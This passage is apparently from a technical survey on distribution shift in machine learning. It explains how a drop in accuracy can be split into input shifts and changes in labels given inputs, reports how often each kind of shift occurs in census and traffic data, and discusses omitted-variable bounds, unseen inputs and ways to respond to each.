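If 10% of patients with a certain record are readmitted at one hospital and 30% at another, the set covers any readmission rate from 10% to 30% for these patients at the target hospital, but not a rate of 50%. The mixture weights are the same at every input, so the set also excludes a target hospital that resembles the first hospital for young patients and the second for old ones.

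Here the data determine the width of the uncertainty set. If all the sources have the same distribution of labels given inputs, the set contains only one distribution, and the problem becomes ordinary adaptation to known target inputs. Group DRO instead mixes the sources' joint distributions, so it also varies the inputs, even though the target's inputs are known. In a simulation with two sources, Guo and colleagues' method had a lower worst-case loss than group DRO or ERM, whatever the balance of the two sources. They measured that loss over their own uncertainty set, so the comparison does not test targets that are not mixtures of the sources.

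### Splitting a drop in performance

With some labeled cases from the target, an analyst can check the assumption instead of bounding its failure. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, split the change in a model's loss between training and target into parts due to inputs and to labels. Let μ_P(x) and μ_Q(x) be the conditional risks in the training and target populations. Comparing them makes sense only at inputs that occur in both, so Cai and colleagues define a shared input distribution with density

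s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)),

where p and q are the training and target densities. The change in loss is then the sum of three terms:

1. E_S[μ_P] − E_P[μ_P], the effect of moving from training inputs to shared inputs
2. E_S[μ_Q − μ_P], the effect of the change in labels at shared inputs
3. E_Q[μ_Q] − E_S[μ_Q], the effect of moving from shared inputs to target inputs

The analyst trains a classifier to estimate π(x), the probability that an input x came from the target data rather than the training data when both are equally represented. Weighting training cases by π(x) and target cases by 1 − π(x) then gives two samples with the shared input distribution.

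Suppose group A makes up 80% of training cases and 20% of target cases, and group B makes up the rest. The model errs on 10% of A in both populations, but its error rate on B is 20% in training and 40% in the target. The shared distribution is half A and half B. The overall error rate rises from 12% to 34%. Moving from the training to the shared distribution adds 3 percentage points, the change in labels given inputs adds 10, and moving from the shared to the target distribution adds 9. The change in labels therefore accounts for about 45% of the drop in accuracy.

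That share depends on the choice of shared distribution. The change in labels accounts for 0.16 of the 0.22 (73%) when evaluated on the target's inputs, but only 0.04 (18%) on the training inputs. A middle term of zero also does not prove that labels given inputs stayed fixed, because increases in loss at some inputs may cancel decreases at others.

The terms suggest different remedies, which Cai and colleagues tried on census data. They trained a model to predict employment among people in West Virginia, deliberately leaving out education. Its accuracy was 70% there and 61% in Maryland, where people tend to be more educated. The method attributed much of the drop to a change in labels given inputs. When they added education and trained a new model in West Virginia, its accuracy in Maryland was 70%.

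They also built two samples with a shift in age. When the training data contained only people aged 25 or under, accuracy on the general population was 66%, and the third term was the largest. Adding data on all ages raised accuracy to 73%. When the training data merely overrepresented young people, the first term was larger, and reweighting the existing data raised accuracy from 69% to 80%. The causes were known in advance in all three cases, so these tested the method under favorable conditions.

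Cai and colleagues also applied the method to the features inside neural networks that classify satellite images. One network was trained to make its features look alike in the training and target data. This reduced the loss from shifts in the features but increased the loss from changes in labels given the features, and the network did no better on the target data than one trained with ERM. The fixed-label assumption can therefore hold for images but fail for the features a model extracts from them.

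### How often each kind of shift occurs

Liu and colleagues used this decomposition on tables of census and traffic data. They report 169 pairs of training and target populations in which accuracy fell by more than eight percentage points. Changes in labels given inputs accounted for more than half of the drop in 87% of the pairs, and for more than 60% of the drop in 70% of the pairs. (Their introduction gives 80% for the share of pairs in which these changes were the main cause.) The table shows the cases they examined most closely. Its last column gives the R² of a straight-line fit between training and target accuracy across many models.

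| Task and shift | Accuracy drop, points | Share due to labels given inputs | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, California to Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% | 0.19 |
| Mobility, Mississippi to Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% | 0.37 |
| Taxi trips, New York to Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% | 0.51 |
| Public health coverage, Nebraska to Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% | 0.38 |
| Traffic accidents, California to Oregon | 21.6 | 60% | 0.04 |
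| Public health coverage, 2010 to 2017 | 6.4 | 13% | 0.75 |
| Income, mostly younger to mostly older people | 11.2 | 0% | 0.84 |

Liu and colleagues constructed the last shift by resampling people within California. Where input shifts dominate, as in the last two rows, the models that do best in training also tend to do best on the target. Elsewhere this relation is much weaker, so results on training data, including worst-case loss over a set of input-only shifts, are a less reliable basis for choosing a model.

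The evidence is more favorable to the assumption that labels given inputs stay fixed when comparing demographic groups within one dataset. Liu and colleagues trained models on the largest group by sex and race in each of five common datasets, including COMPAS, and tested them on the smallest. The models did nearly as well as the best models for the smallest groups. This shows that the same predictions work in both groups, though not that the label probabilities are equal. If people with the same record re-offend at a rate of 60% in one group and 90% in another, predicting re-offending is best for both, but the error rate is 40% in the first group and 10% in the second.

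The August 2025 revision of *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the study to eight datasets, 172 pairs of distributions and 45 methods. Conditional shifts were still the most common, and robust methods did no better than ordinary ones. The type of model and the tuning mattered more than the uncertainty set or its size. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) tests methods on 7,650 shifts between places in census data and attributes the prevalence of conditional shifts in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders.

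### Variables that language models omit

The assumption can fail for text, even though annotators usually label text, like images, from the input alone. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, give two reasons. Some variables that affect the label are outside the text, such as who wrote or labeled it. Others are in the text but missing from the model's numerical representation of it. For example, a reader may notice sarcasm that the representation does not capture. If sarcasm is more common in the target data, texts with the same representation will have a different mix of labels there than in the training data.

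The usual adjustment reweights labeled training texts to match unlabeled target texts, using only their representations. Lin and colleagues bound the resulting error in the estimated target loss by

ρ C_Y C_D σ ν.

The analyst can estimate two of these factors. σ is the root mean square error in predicting the loss from the representation, and ν is the root mean square of the density ratio between target and training representations. The other three depend on the omitted variables:

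- C_Y² is the share of the remaining variation in the loss that they explain.
- C_D² is the proportion by which including them would increase the mean squared density ratio.
- ρ is the correlation between their effects on the predicted loss and on the density ratio.

Suppose σ = 0.4 and ν = 1.5. If the omitted variables explain 9% of the remaining variation in the loss and would raise the mean squared density ratio by 25%, then C_Y = 0.3 and C_D = 0.5. With ρ = 1, the bound is 0.09, so if the adjusted loss is 0.25, the true loss could be as high as 0.34.

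These factors are averages over the population, so a rare extreme case affects them less than it affects δ. But the bound applies to one target with known texts, not to every subpopulation above a minimum size. Lin and colleagues suggest benchmarking the unknown factors against observed data. With target labels, an analyst can also increase the factors until the bound matches the measured loss, which shows how strong the omitted variables would have to be to explain that loss. In their experiments, training against the bound gave better results on the target than the standard adjustments did.

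### Inputs that never occurred in training

Even if labels given inputs stay fixed, reweighting cannot represent an input that is absent from the training data. Subbaswamy and colleagues give the example of judging a model for intensive care with emergency department data, which cannot include some events that occur in intensive care. Target-anchored methods have this limit too, and Kepplinger and Vidyashankar assume that the training and target inputs overlap.

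The data cannot show whether the fixed-label assumption holds at inputs with no training probability. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, point out that the training distribution of labels is undefined there, so the average difference between the training and target label distributions over all target inputs can take any value. They instead compare labels at nearby inputs, using a plan that moves the training inputs to the target inputs while keeping the average distance moved small. A small penalty makes the plan unique. The average distance moved measures the input shift, and the average distance between the label distributions at the two ends of each move measures the label shift. If the loss changes gradually with the inputs and labels, the target loss is at most the training loss plus a multiple of each shift.

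Both quantities can be estimated from labeled samples, but the second does not test whether labels given inputs stay fixed. Suppose the label always equals the input, with training inputs between 0 and 1 and target inputs between 1 and 2. The labeling rule is the same in both populations, yet the measured label shift is 1 because every move connects inputs with different labels. Chen and Xia's measure helps bound the target loss, but a positive value may reflect only the distance between the inputs.

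Unlabeled target inputs are enough to estimate what fraction of the target is unlike the training data. If a classifier trained to distinguish target inputs from training inputs can identify some target inputs with near certainty, the training data contain few or no similar cases. Suppose these inputs make up 10% of the target, the error rate on them is unknown, and the error rate on the rest is at most 0.20. The overall error rate can then be as high as 0.9 × 0.20 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.28.

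### Recording variables, widening the set or collecting labels

Recording the missing variable is the best response when someone can name it and the data are obtainable. The variable can be added to the core attributes Z without becoming an input to the model. If the hospital records whether patients live alone and includes this in Z, the worst-case loss rises from 0.20 to 0.525, the clinic's actual error rate. Using the variable as an input as well may reduce the error, as education did in Maryland. But each added variable makes the conditional risk harder to estimate, so it makes sense to add those likely to affect the label and to differ between populations.

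If the variable is known to matter but nobody can measure it, the analyst can widen the uncertainty set. Data from several sites can justify using a mixture of their label distributions, and expert knowledge may justify a value of δ or Γ. If neither is available, the analyst can use the more pessimistic joint set.

When the target population is known and accessible, collecting a small labeled sample is often the better choice. Labels for fifty randomly chosen patients from the clinic would estimate the error rate with a standard error of about seven percentage points, enough to distinguish 52.5% from 20%. Retraining needs more labels, and Liu and colleagues suggest collecting them where models of the two populations disagree most. They fit one model to each population, weighted to the shared input distribution, and use a shallow decision tree to find the inputs on which the predictions differ.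 Between California and Puerto Rico, the income models disagreed most about college-educated people in business and education jobs. This search covers only inputs that both populations contain, so the analyst has to sample inputs found only in the target population separately.
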